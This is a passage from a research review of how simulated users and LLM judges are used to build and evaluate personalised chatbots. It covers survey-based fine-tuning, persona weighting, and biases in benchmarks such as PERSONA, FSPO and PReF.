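Garzón and colleagues also used personas from the General Social Survey to try to reproduce an earlier American study of retirement saving. That study found that people saved more if they tolerated financial risk, thought about the future or knew about retirement planning, and that the effect of each trait depended on the others. Demographic personas reproduced the three separate effects. Only the survey-anchored personas reproduced any of the interactions, and even they got the size or direction of some effects wrong. Interactions matter for personalisation because the best response to someone with two traits can differ from the best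 response to someone with only one of them. A cautious investor who knows a lot about finance may want detailed figures, while an equally cautious beginner may want a simple recommendation.

### Training a model on survey results

Fine-tuning changes how a model uses the information it receives, whereas richer personas change the information itself. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset built from Pew Research Center polls. Its training portion has 3,229 questions, with the distribution of answers from each of 22 groups of Americans, such as Republicans or people living in the South. Given a question and the name of a group, the model learns to give each answer a probability equal to the share of the group that chose it.

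The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is

D = p_1 log(p_1/q_1) + p_2 log(p_2/q_2) + …,

where p_k is the real share choosing answer k and q_k is the model's probability for it. If a group splits 60/40, a prediction of 60/40 has a loss of 0 and one of 50/50 has a loss of only 0.02. The 98/2 split that preference training can produce from the same group has a loss of 0.90. The method therefore strongly penalises this collapse towards the majority.

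Suh and colleagues then tested four open models on polls they had not been trained on. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into another. Fine-tuning reduced the distance from the human answers from 0.138 to 0.094 for Llama-3-70B, the best of the four. By comparison, the distance was 0.178 for guessing every option equally often and 0.031 for a second sample of people. They report reductions of 32 to 46 per cent across models, which is a substantial improvement, but even the best model remained about three times as far from the human answers as the second human sample.

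The benefit extended to groups outside the training data. One fine-tuned model was trained without any results broken down by age. For age groups, it still closed about 45 per cent of the gap between ordinary prompting and a second human sample, nearly as much as for the groups it had trained on. More data would help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the dataset gave about three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring one of their models to a distance of 0.07.

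SubPOP predicts how answers are distributed within a group, but a benchmark for personalisation needs simulated individuals. Builders could draw each simulated user's answer from the distribution predicted for that user's group, which would restore disagreement within the group. But if they drew every answer separately, knowing a user's answer to one question would not help predict the next once the group was known, so a personalised model could learn nothing about the user beyond their group.

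Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on individuals instead. With both interview and survey answers, its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. With demographics alone, the fine-tuned model reached only 62.2 per cent, so training did not make up for the lack of detail in the personas. The training data included other participants' answers to the test questions. When such answers exist, simpler methods also work well. A conventional prediction program trained on them scored 72.6 per cent, about the same as Claude scored without them. But a prompted language model can also answer questions that nobody has yet asked people, which a benchmark of new responses requires.

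### Choosing personas that add up to a population

Builders without detailed records of individuals can create many personas and keep those that together resemble a real population. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, started with posts from Reddit, Twitter and blogs. A language model condensed each author's posts into a short persona, and quality checks left about 160,000 of them. A model playing each persona then filled in a personality questionnaire that a million people had completed. The team gave persona i the weight

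w_i = (density of human answers near persona i) / (density of persona answers near persona i).

Suppose 30 per cent of people are withdrawn but only 10 per cent of personas are. Withdrawn personas get a weight of 30/10, or 3, and the others get 70/90, or about 0.78. The team dropped the 30 per cent of personas with the lowest weights, then sampled from the rest, favouring those whose answers were closest to those of the people they were matched with.

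Hu and colleagues report that the selected personas matched human data better than existing collections did on seven sets of questions, including some unrelated to the personality test. However, selection cannot add kinds of people who are missing from the original pool of personas, and in *The Persona Fidelity Gap* more than 90 per cent of real shoppers had no simulated user similar to them. Even a population with the right mix of personalities may have the wrong mix of preferences about chatbot responses.

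Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, do not try to make any simulated user resemble a real person. Their method invents users with varied attributes, favouring attributes that produce disagreement. It then finds weights for a small set of these users so that their combined answers match published survey totals:

share choosing answer k ≈ w_1 d_1k + w_2 d_2k + …,

where w_j is the weight of user j, and d_jk is 1 if that user chooses answer k and 0 otherwise. The method fits the weights on some of a survey's questions and predicts the totals for the others.

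Across 14 Pew surveys, the mean squared error was 0.014, roughly equivalent to missing each answer's share by 12 percentage points. That was 41 per cent better than ordinary prompting, at a cost of about $0.80 per survey. On the World Values Survey, a varied set of simulated users did better on average than users designed for the country in question, although the country-specific users helped on questions where cultures differ sharply.

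Many different sets of users can produce the same totals. Suppose half of a population wants short answers, and half of that same population wants formal language. In one simulation, the same people want both, while in another, everyone who wants short answers wants casual language. Both match the totals, but a personalised model that learns a user wants short answers should write formally in the first simulation and casually in the second. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) proposes measures for detecting simulated respondents who do not resemble real ones even when the totals match.

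### When one level improves and another gets worse

Variance collapse shows that the best guesses about individuals need not add up to an accurate population, and richer personas do not remove this problem. Suppose 60 per cent of a group prefers response A, and an interview would divide the group into two equal halves, one in which 90 per cent prefer A and one in which 30 per cent do. A simulated user can either give the most likely answer for its persona or choose at random in proportion to the probabilities.

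| What the persona contains | How the simulated user answers | Matches its real person | Simulated share preferring A (real share 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | Most likely answer | 60% | 100% |
| Group only | In proportion | 52% | 60% |
| Group and interview | Most likely answer | 80% | 50% |
| Group and interview | In proportion | 70% | 60% |

Changing how the simulated users answer improves either the individual matches or the estimate of the overall share, but makes the other worse. The interview makes the individual matches more accurate under both ways of answering, and it greatly reduces the error in the overall share when users give their most likely answer.

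In Park and colleagues' economic games, fine-tuning reduced the average error to 0.24, below that of any prompted simulation, but the model achieved this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

Prompt wording can cause a similar conflict. Huang and Lee gave three models six demographic facts about each of 340 respondents to the General Social Survey and asked the models to predict how that person felt about vaccines. They varied where the prompt mentioned the respondent's party and whether its wording was casual or resembled a formal survey record. They scored individual predictions with weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

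On a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa by 0.046 on average, but it also moved the distribution of answers further from the real one, by 0.036 on a measure that started at 0.37. The same change brought the distribution closer for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Choosing a prompt by its individual accuracy on one model could therefore make the simulated population's distribution of answers less accurate on another.

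Such conflicts were uncommon in this experiment, where 15 of the 17 clear changes in distribution that Huang and Lee found were improvements. Claude's higher kappa was also not a real gain in precision, because its mean squared error rose slightly. Kappa accounts for how widely the predictions are spread, so it can rise even when the predictions get no closer to people's answers.

Researchers at Prolific, which supplied PRISM's participants, simulated 996 Americans who had answered questions on politics and consumer products. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, giving the model a demographic persona for each person produced roughly three times as much error in the overall distribution of answers as asking it to estimate that distribution directly. The personas' answers clustered around stereotypes. Adding interview transcripts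 halved the loss of variance, but the direct estimate was still more accurate.

Asking each persona for a probability distribution instead of a single answer helped more, cutting the error by 35 to 48 per cent. If the tripled error fell by that much, it would still be at least one and a half times the error of the direct estimate. No method was as accurate as a second human sample. The method that reproduced the distribution worst was among the best at identifying the most popular answer, as we would expect if nearly every simulated user gave that answer. Prolific has an interest in these results because it sells access to human respondents, but other researchers have found the same collapse.

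The direct estimate is of little use for testing personalisation because it does not represent individual users. Probabilities for each persona do represent them, but do not necessarily remove stereotypes, as Chen and colleagues found in their experiment.

### How much human data the remedies need

Interviews and survey anchors require detailed information from every person a benchmark simulates. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, whereas PRISM's participants received about £10.50 each for rating real chatbot responses. Interviewing people to simulate their ratings can therefore cost more than collecting the ratings directly, unless researchers reuse the simulated users several times.

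AI interviewers make interviews cheaper. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) estimates that $5,000 pays for about 150 half-hour interviews by an AI but only about 30 by a professional. The AI interviews still cost about $33 per person, including platform fees.

SubPOP, the selected personas and *Prompts to Proxies* save more because they use existing human data, but this depends on finding data about the right subject. There are decades of polls on trust in government, but no survey covers how different groups would rate next year's chatbot responses. Statistical correction, which adjusts simulated results with a small human sample, also needs new ratings. Asking each persona for probabilities needs no extra human data, though checking whether it worked requires a comparison with people.

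### From survey questions to AI responses

The tests of interviews, survey anchors, SubPOP and selected personas compared simulated and real answers to surveys, questionnaires, games or experiments, not judgements of chatbot responses. The closest to a test of such judgements is *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* (Wang and Siu, 2026). Wang and Siu interviewed office workers and other professionals about how they work, built a simulated user from each interview, and asked both the person and the simulated user to evaluate ideas for new AI products. The simulated users reproduced the overall distribution of evaluations, but not the evaluations of the individuals they were based on. This would be enough to estimate how popular a product might be, but a personalised model has to work out what each person wants.

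Agarwal and colleagues tested, for India, whether survey answers make better training data than invented personas. They used the same procedure to generate about 5,000 preference pairs from PLURAL's survey respondents and 5,000 from PersonaHub personas that mentioned India. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. GPT-5 Mini scored the models' responses to everyday dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions. The table shows how far the scores were from India's published profile, on a scale from 1 to 7.

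| Training data | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | n/a |
| Invented personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| Survey respondents, same amount of data | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| Survey respondents, full Indian dataset | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The survey answers were more than twice as useful as the invented personas. This is a fair comparison of two sources of data, but it covers one country and measures closeness to a national average profile, which comes from a survey of middle managers. The training also removed much of the difference between countries. Across five countries, the trained models differed from one another only 18 per cent as much as the real profiles did. Training a model to imitate the preferred responses, instead of using DPO, raised this to 30 per cent.

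In a blind comparison with the original model, the evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also picked the trained model's responses as more typical of their country about 66 per cent of the time. The preference was clear in India and Japan but not in Brazil. The team had chosen the 36 dilemmas on which the automated scores differed most, so the difference would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. Evaluators also said which response better matched their own values, but the paper analyses only their judgements about the country.

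## How a synthetic benchmark can overstate or hide progress

The gain from personalisation depends on how much users disagree and who disagrees with whom, so a simulation that gets the pattern of disagreement wrong also misestimates the gain. In the earlier example of two equal groups, 60 per cent of real users in group A and 45 per cent in group B prefer response 1. In the simulation, the shares are 95 and 10 per cent. A pooled model gives everyone response 1 because most users prefer it overall. A personalised model gives response 1 to group A and response 2 to group B. The table shows the share of users who get the response they prefer, and adds a second simulation in which the groups do not differ. All the numbers are illustrative.

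| | Group A prefers response 1 | Group B prefers response 1 | Pooled model | Personalised model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 57.5% | 5 points |
| Difference exaggerated | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 92.5% | 40 points |
| Difference erased | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0 points |

The pooled model gets the same score in every row. A researcher who compared the simulated users with an opinion poll, or with real users' verdict on the pooled model, would find nothing wrong with either simulation.

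The two models differ only in how they treat group B. Let w be group B's share of the population and p the share of the group that prefers response 1. Switching the group to response 2 raises the share of satisfied members from p to 1 − p, so

gain = w(1 − 2p).

The gain is 0.5 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.05 for real users and 0.5 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.40 for the first simulation. Small errors matter a lot when a group is almost evenly split. If a simulation puts group B at 40 per cent instead of 45, the gain doubles to 10 points, and at 50 per cent it disappears. In Verasight's test, simulated estimates for the main demographic groups were off by about 8 points on average.

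Simulations can hide gains in practice too. Zollo and colleagues avoided persona prompts because they found that such prompts produce more uniform preferences than people have. If one answer suits most simulated users on nearly every prompt, a pooled model already scores well, and a method that serves minorities better can raise the score only slightly. The calculation also leaves out differences within groups. A method that learned each real person's taste could satisfy far more than 57.5 per cent of users. A simulation that redraws each group member's choice at random every time would hide that gain as well, because its users have no lasting individual tastes to learn.

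### One model writes, rewrites and judges

PERSONA shows how a benchmark's design can inflate a gain even further. GPT-4 wrote both the generic answer and the personalised rewrite in each preference pair. When Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the pairs as the persona, it picked the rewrite 96 per cent of the time.

That figure could be the same whether the rewrites suit real people well or badly. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly believes that bus drivers dislike arguments about budgets. It removes the budget argument from the rewrite, then prefers the rewrite because the argument is gone. Now suppose a share g of real people with these profiles would choose the rewrite. A method that always produces the rewrite beats one that always produces the generic answer by 96 − 4 = 92 points on the benchmark, but among real people it wins by

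g − (1 − g) = 2g − 1.

The real gain is 30 points if g is 65 per cent and zero if g is 50 per cent, but the benchmark reports 92 points in both cases.

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. This is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answers highly may have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's score for its own answer with a separate "gold" judgement of the answer's quality, and counts only the difference as bias. *UDA* (2025) had models judge pairs of answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions, and found that self-preference ranged from −38 to +90 per cent, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did.

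When GPT-4 scores a new method on PERSONA, it is usually judging another model's text, but that model may have learned from text that GPT-4 wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested in *Preference Leakage* whether this is enough to bias the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other.

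The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o picks its student in 60 per cent of contests and Gemini picks that student in 40 per cent, the average is 50 per cent and GPT-4o's rate exceeds it by 20 per cent. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 per cent, averaged over two sets of questions. If the bias was equal on both sides, each judge gave its own student about 62 per cent of the wins, while the other judge gave that student about 38 per cent. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' writing, so asking a judge whether a response looks familiar would not expose the bias.

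The bias depended on how the student had learned:

| How the student learned from the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the judge's answers | 23.6% |
| DPO, using the judge's choices between pairs of responses | 5.2% |
| Seeing a few of the judge's answers in the prompt | −2.7% |

Many personalisation methods use some form of DPO, so the second row is the most encouraging for PERSONA. In that experiment, though, the judge only chose between responses, whereas GPT-4 wrote PERSONA's preferred responses, so the true figure for a method trained on PERSONA could be higher. Li and colleagues also found more leakage on subjective questions than on mathematics, and nearly all of PERSONA's questions are subjective. The bias matters most when a benchmark compares a model trained on GPT-4's text with one that was not. If both models learned from GPT-4, much of the advantage should cancel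 out.

Using a different judge lowers the leakage score but does not eliminate it. The score fell to 8.9 per cent when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and to 2.8 per cent with judges from older series. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero even before the judges were changed. Since the score only measures differences between judges, this may mean that neither judge was biased or that both were biased toward the same style.

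Automated judges may share tastes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge, called a decision model, and found that the two made many of the same mistakes. A second decision model, from a different company, showed the same pattern. A panel of judges from several companies can therefore agree with one another and still be wrong about people.

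Shared errors can also hide progress. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to mark other models' answers to questions with known answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It overrated models from its own company most. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself. Preferences have no answer key, but the same could happen to a personalised model that predicts an unusual user's preferences better than GPT-4 does, because it would lose marks wherever it departed from GPT-4's predictions.

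### The method and the judge read the same persona

In the main test of PERSONA Bench, the software released with PERSONA, the tested model answers a question for a persona. GPT-4 then reads the same persona and decides whether the answer needs revising to suit it. Castricato and colleagues found that models that did not see the persona passed about 5 per cent of the time, regardless of size. Models that saw the persona did best when they first summarised the parts relevant to the question. Reasoning step by step without summarising first often made the results worse.

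These scores measure how well a model uses a description that the judge also sees. They do not show that real people would be unhappy with 95 per cent of generic answers. A real user's preference may depend on something the description omits, and a chatbot in ordinary use has to infer most of what the description contains.

Evidence from real users suggests that the persona matters much less than PERSONA's 5 per cent implies. Dong, Hu and Collier (*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, 2024) asked GPT-4 to predict which of two responses a PRISM participant had preferred. Their results work out at 72.7 per cent correct both when GPT-4 saw the participant's full profile and when it saw only their religion. The two responses often differed so much in quality that GPT-4 could pick the preferred one without knowing much about the person. PERSONA largely removes such differences by using one model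 for every response. That is a reasonable way to study personalisation, but real users weigh quality as well as personal fit, so the persona affects choices more in the benchmark than it would in real use.

A judge that knows the persona may also reward a response just for mentioning it. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) took facts about users from real chat histories and had five models write a generic and a personalised response to each prompt. Three human annotators found the personalised response no better than the generic one in 54.6 per cent of cases. All five models, acting as judges, rated the personalised responses higher than the annotators did. Some favoured openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning", even when the rest of the response was hardly tailored to the user.

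The models that used such phrases most often as writers also tended to reward them most as judges, with a correlation of 0.90 across only five models. Exceptions included GPT-5.4, which barely reacted to the phrases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which penalised them more than people did. PERSONA Bench tries to avoid the problem by asking for subtle personalisation, but in one check GPT-4o still classed about a third of the answers as unsubtle.

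*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) compared a synthetic test with real users of the same system, a research assistant that suggests ways to tailor a literature report. A judge given a synthetic user's profile chose the personalised suggestions over the generic ones 91 to 95 per cent of the time. Five real users in a pilot study liked about 60 per cent of each kind, but all five preferred the finished personalised reports to the generic ones. The synthetic test therefore overstated the appeal of the personalised suggestions, though it correctly indicated that personalisation could help.

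In a larger study with 21 users, Balepur and colleagues asked four language models to predict which profiles, suggestions and parts of reports had satisfied the users. The models saw the same material as the users, plus six examples, but none did significantly better than always guessing the most common verdict.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. *PersEvalBench* (2026) includes 36 responses that made too little use of what the assistant knew about the user. Human annotators caught 94.4 per cent of these failures, and the best language model caught 63.9 per cent. A judge that misses such failures scores generic answers too highly and would understate the gain from personalisation. The annotators caught only 56.3 per cent of responses that made too much of the user's details. The choice of judge can therefore change which failures a benchmark misses and which method looks better.

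SynthLabs, the company behind PERSONA, offers another test that avoids some of this subjectivity. It pairs personas that differ in known ways and asks questions that have "objectively different answers" for each. This makes marking easier, but it risks testing reading comprehension. Dong and colleagues describe the same problem with a dataset on which GPT-4 scored 94.6 per cent. If a profile says someone enjoys outdoor activities, it takes little insight to choose "I love hiking" over "I prefer watching movies indoors" for that person.

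PERSONA Bench also reports whether a model succeeds at least once in up to 16 attempts. If attempts were independent, a model whose answers pass 5 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in 16 attempts 56 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^16 = 0.56). This measure favours models whose answers vary, and Llama 3 70B overtook every OpenAI model that Castricato and colleagues tested on it. A user who reads only the first answer would not benefit from the extra attempts.

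### Questions chosen for disagreement

PERSONA uses only the 48 per cent of PRISM's opening messages that passed its filters for controversial questions. Filtering makes sense because a question to which everyone wants the same answer cannot show whether personalisation works, and including thousands of such questions would waste money. But the average gain then applies only to questions like those that passed.

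Suppose personalisation gains 10 points on these questions and nothing on others. If the kept questions represent a share s of what users ask, then

average gain = s × 10 points.

Across all of PRISM's opening messages, s is 0.48 and the average gain is 4.8 points. The share in everyday use is probably lower, because PRISM steered most conversations towards values or controversy. If a tenth of a chatbot's requests are of this kind, the average gain falls to 1 point. These figures are illustrative, because personalisation may also help with other requests, such as those for recipes or computer code.

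The filter can also hide gains. GPT-4 keeps questions on which it predicts people will disagree, which are likely to be the same ones on which its simulated users disagree. It may drop a request for help with a condolence letter, even though one person wants something plain and another wants a religious tone. A method that detects such differences well would not score higher for it.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used only controversial prompts from PRISM. Two benchmarks that do this may give similar results for a method partly because both leave out the same everyday questions.

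### Users who never change their minds

Real people contradict themselves, misread responses, lose interest or want something different on another day. The simulated users in PERSONA have fixed preferences and those in FSPO have nearly fixed ones, which makes them easier to learn from than real people.

Suppose half of all users generally like short answers and half like long ones, so a pooled model satisfies 50 per cent of them. Each user picks the type they generally like with probability q and the other type the rest of the time. A personalised model watches a few choices, assumes that the user likes the type they picked most often, and supplies it from then on. If it identifies the right type with probability c, the share of satisfied users is

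cq + (1 − c)(1 − q).

The table compares consistent users, with q = 0.96, and less consistent ones, with q = 0.75.

| Choices observed | Consistent users: type identified | Consistent users: satisfied | Less consistent users: type identified | Less consistent users: satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% | 75% | 63% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 96% | 90% | 70% |
| 11 | 100% | 96% | 97% | 73% |

After one choice, the gain over the pooled model is 42 points with consistent users but only about 13 with less consistent ones. The method needs 11 choices from a less consistent user to infer their type with the same confidence as after one choice from a consistent user. Even then, it satisfies less consistent users only 73 per cent of the time, because they sometimes want what the other type wants. A benchmark with unusually consistent users therefore exaggerates how quickly a method learns and how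 much it can eventually gain.

How consistent people are depends on the task. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their survey answers after two weeks, but choosing between two chatbot responses may be easier or harder than answering a survey. A simulation can also be too noisy. Some of Bang and colleagues' attempts to make simulated users more varied left them less consistent than people, and this inconsistency would make a good method look slow to learn.

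Synthetic users can also supply far more data than real ones. *Drift* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) used GPT-4 to label an average of 7,645 examples for each synthetic persona, compared with an average of 19.5 for each PRISM user. It then trained a separate reward model on each persona's examples to score new responses. The personalisation method needs only 50 to 100 examples per user, but a typical PRISM user has too few examples to train a comparable reward model for scoring. Only a few PRISM users provided even 50 examples, and *Drift* tested its method on six of them.

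### What PERSONA's human check measured

Castricato and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people imitating personas. They recruited 80 participants through Prolific and assigned four to each of 20 personas. For each of 10 questions per persona, participants chose the answer that the persona would prefer. The team took the majority answer from three of the four participants and measured how often GPT-4 chose the same one.

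The measure was Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two raters each choose the first answer half the time, they agree by chance on 50 per cent of questions. Agreement on 80 per cent gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6, and agreement on 90 per cent gives 0.8. GPT-4's kappas were concentrated between 0.6 and 0.8, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. For a persona with ten questions, this is the difference between eight matching answers and nine. The paper also reports that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did.

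Participants were instructed to answer as the persona would, "not based on your personal preferences". The experiment didn't ask people who fit the personas, such as a retired manager from the Philippines, which answers they preferred. It shows that GPT-4 and people draw similar conclusions from a written description. This is useful, since a model that couldn't do it would make a poor simulated user. But people who imagine what a churchgoing bus driver wants may rely on the same stereotypes as GPT-4.

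Dong and colleagues took 300 answers from Pew surveys and asked outside raters and GPT-4 to guess, from the respondent's profile, which of two answers the respondent had given. The raters' majority vote was right 63.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3 per cent of the time. GPT-4 did about as well as people, but neither did much better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

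GPT-4 and the human imitators could easily have high agreement with each other even if each were right about the real person only 63 per cent of the time.

| GPT-4 and imitators agree | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 53% | 27% |
| 90% of the time | 58% | 32% |

If neither becomes more accurate, closer agreement also means more shared mistakes. These figures show that a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 is compatible with an accuracy of 63 per cent. They do not estimate PERSONA's accuracy, because they combine results from two different studies.

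Dong and colleagues found a partial remedy in asking GPT-4 to state its confidence. It was right in 79.2 per cent of the cases where it was most certain, but these made up only 48 of the 300 cases. A benchmark restricted to such cases would mostly cover people whose profiles make their opinions obvious.

Researchers still use checks like PERSONA's. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) had nine computer science graduate students make 419 comparisons between pairs of responses on behalf of the people described in user profiles. Those people did not take part. The automated judge agreed with the students' majority choice 90 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.80), and the paper concludes that the judge is a reliable proxy for human preferences. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 conference on language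 processing and found that only two ran studies with real end users.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. Castricato and colleagues also support PERSONA by noting that different models made similar choices when imitating the same persona. But when Zhang and colleagues asked which facts about a user should affect a response, language models agreed with one another more than people did, with an average kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.43. Between models and people, it was only 0.30. The models considered 40 to 60 per cent of the facts relevant, while each person considered about 20 per cent relevant. Here too, the human annotators were judging on behalf of other users.

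### The case for a fixed judge

Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's feedback may not perfectly match human preferences, that the personas cover only the United States, and that role-playing may work less well for marginalised groups. They also note that kappa measures consistency and may not capture whether a response is appropriate in context, and they call for field tests with real users. They defend the design by arguing that a fixed judge lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions, and Kim and colleagues make the same argument for their synthetic personas.

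The argument is sound if the judge's errors affect all methods equally. Suppose method A would satisfy 60 per cent of real users and method B 58 per cent. A judge that adds 5 points to both scores still ranks A first and gets the difference right. If it adds 5 points only to B, perhaps because B learned from GPT-4's writing, B wins by 3 points. Repeating the test would give the same wrong ranking, and that consistency might make the ranking more convincing. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users recovered the coarse ranking of methods, which suggests that a judge can make errors and still rank methods correctly when the differences between them are large.

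The judge also has to remain available. When Li and colleagues ran a follow-up test for their study of preference leakage, Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, so they used Gemini 2.0. Researchers can keep using PERSONA's stored preference pairs to test reward models after GPT-4 is no longer available. But they would need another judge to score a new chatbot's responses, and the new scores would not be directly comparable with the old ones.

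## What happens when methods built on synthetic preferences meet real users

FSPO and PReF each use simulated users to build a personalisation method, and also test it on people. In both studies, participants chose between a personalised response and a response from another model. If the other model is a generic one that never saw the preference data, a win could come from the extra training as well as from adapting to the user. Only a win over a single model trained on the same preferences, pooled across users, isolates the gain from personalisation.

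### FSPO: from simulated users to 50 people

To teach FSPO to infer tastes from a few choices, Singh and colleagues take one simulated user at a time, put several of that user's choices into the prompt, and train the model on another choice by the same user. The training objective is IPO, a relative of DPO. For a preferred response y and a rejected response y′, it is

h = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)),

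loss = (h − 1/(2β))²,

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model and β is a constant. The quantity h measures how much more the training has raised the probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, and the loss is smallest when h reaches a fixed target. Once trained, the model can adapt to a new person without further training, because that person's choices simply go into the prompt.

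The synthetic test used the Roleplay personas. GPT-4o read each user's description and chose between a model's response and one from the generic model, Llama 3.2 3B.

| Model | Win rate over the generic model |
|---|---|
| Generic model shown the user's choices | 63.2% |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 67.3% |
| Pooled model, trained with IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, describing the user before answering | 90.3% |
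| Generic model given the full persona | 90.9% |

VPL, an earlier personalisation method, condenses a user's choices into a list of numbers and feeds them to a reward model. It did worse here than the pooled model, which had no information about the user. FSPO's win rate against the generic model was 33 points above an even split, and the pooled model's was 22 points above, so most of FSPO's apparent advantage did not require personalisation. FSPO's advantage over the pooled model depended on having enough choices to learn from. With eight choices it won 82.6 per cent of the time, but with four it won 72.1 per cent, no better than the pooled model.

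For the human study, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, spread evenly across genders and continents. Each participant chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and FSPO used these choices to personalise its responses to 11 more. The researchers had the generic model write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as FSPO did, and matched the number of viewpoints in the two responses. These controls make it less likely that length or layout decided the result. The questions, like Roleplay's, avoided contested values, so the study does not show whether FSPO can serve people who disagree about religion or politics.

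Participants preferred FSPO to the generic model 68.2 per cent of the time, and to a model trained by imitation on the same synthetic dataset 72.3 per cent of the time. The imitation-trained model is closer to a pooled baseline, but it was not trained on which responses users reject, and it seems to have been slightly easier to beat than the generic model. No participant compared FSPO with the pooled IPO model that had done so well on simulated users.

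A rough calculation shows why this matters. If each model had a single level of quality that explained all its wins, the odds would combine as follows:

odds of FSPO beating pooled = (odds of FSPO beating generic) / (odds of pooled beating generic).

Among simulated users, FSPO's odds of beating the generic model are 4.75 and the pooled model's are 2.62. The ratio is 1.81, so FSPO should beat the pooled model about 64 per cent of the time. Among people, FSPO's odds against the generic model are only 2.14. If people would prefer the pooled model to the generic one 60 per cent of the time, FSPO should beat the pooled model 59 per cent of the time. But if the pooled model did as well with people as with simulated users, FSPO would beat it only 45 per cent of the time, and personalisation would have made the responses worse. The human study is compatible with either result.

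### PReF: 28 volunteers and a generic opponent

For their human study, Shenfeld and colleagues learned PReF's shared reward functions entirely from the 84 simulated users in their Attributes set, and used real people only to determine the weights on those functions.

The 28 volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF selected the first 15 pairs to reveal as much as possible about the volunteer, each time picking the pair for which the weights that were still plausible gave the most different predictions. For example, if earlier choices showed that someone liked short answers but not whether they liked formal ones, PReF could offer two short answers that differed in formality. In a synthetic test, 15 pairs chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random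 ones.

The remaining 15 comparisons tested the method. GPT-4o wrote a response to each prompt, then many revisions of it based on randomly chosen traits. PReF picked the revision that best fitted the volunteer's weights. Volunteers preferred this revision to the original 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 57.4 to 76.6). They could also choose neither, which counted as a tie.

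Some volunteers preferred the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Because of this variation, the confidence interval is 19 points wide, instead of the roughly 9 points it would have been if all 420 test answers had been independent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of traits may not have included anything that mattered to the indifferent volunteers.

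PReF's human study, like FSPO's, did not compare it with a pooled model. Among simulated users, PReF clearly beat a pooled model, by around 10 per cent in one set and over 25 per cent in the other. The volunteers might also have preferred almost any careful revision to GPT-4o's first attempt. Showing each volunteer the revision selected for someone else would have tested this easily. If volunteers liked that revision just as much, the result would be due to revision rather than personalisation. However, this control could not measure the gain from personalisation exactly, because a mismatched revision could be worse than a pooled response.

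| | FSPO | PReF |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate over a generic model, simulated users | 82.6% | 83% after 10 choices, 85% after 20 |
| Win rate over a generic model, people | 68.2% | 67% |
| Choices each person supplied | 9 | 15 |
| People | 50, through Prolific | 28, at two universities |
| Pooled model trained on preferences, simulated users | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled model trained on preferences, people | No | No |

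Both methods beat the generic model with real users, but their win rates were only about half as far above 50% as with simulated users. The two tests used different questions, so the difference cannot be attributed to the users alone.

### Predicting choices that people have already made

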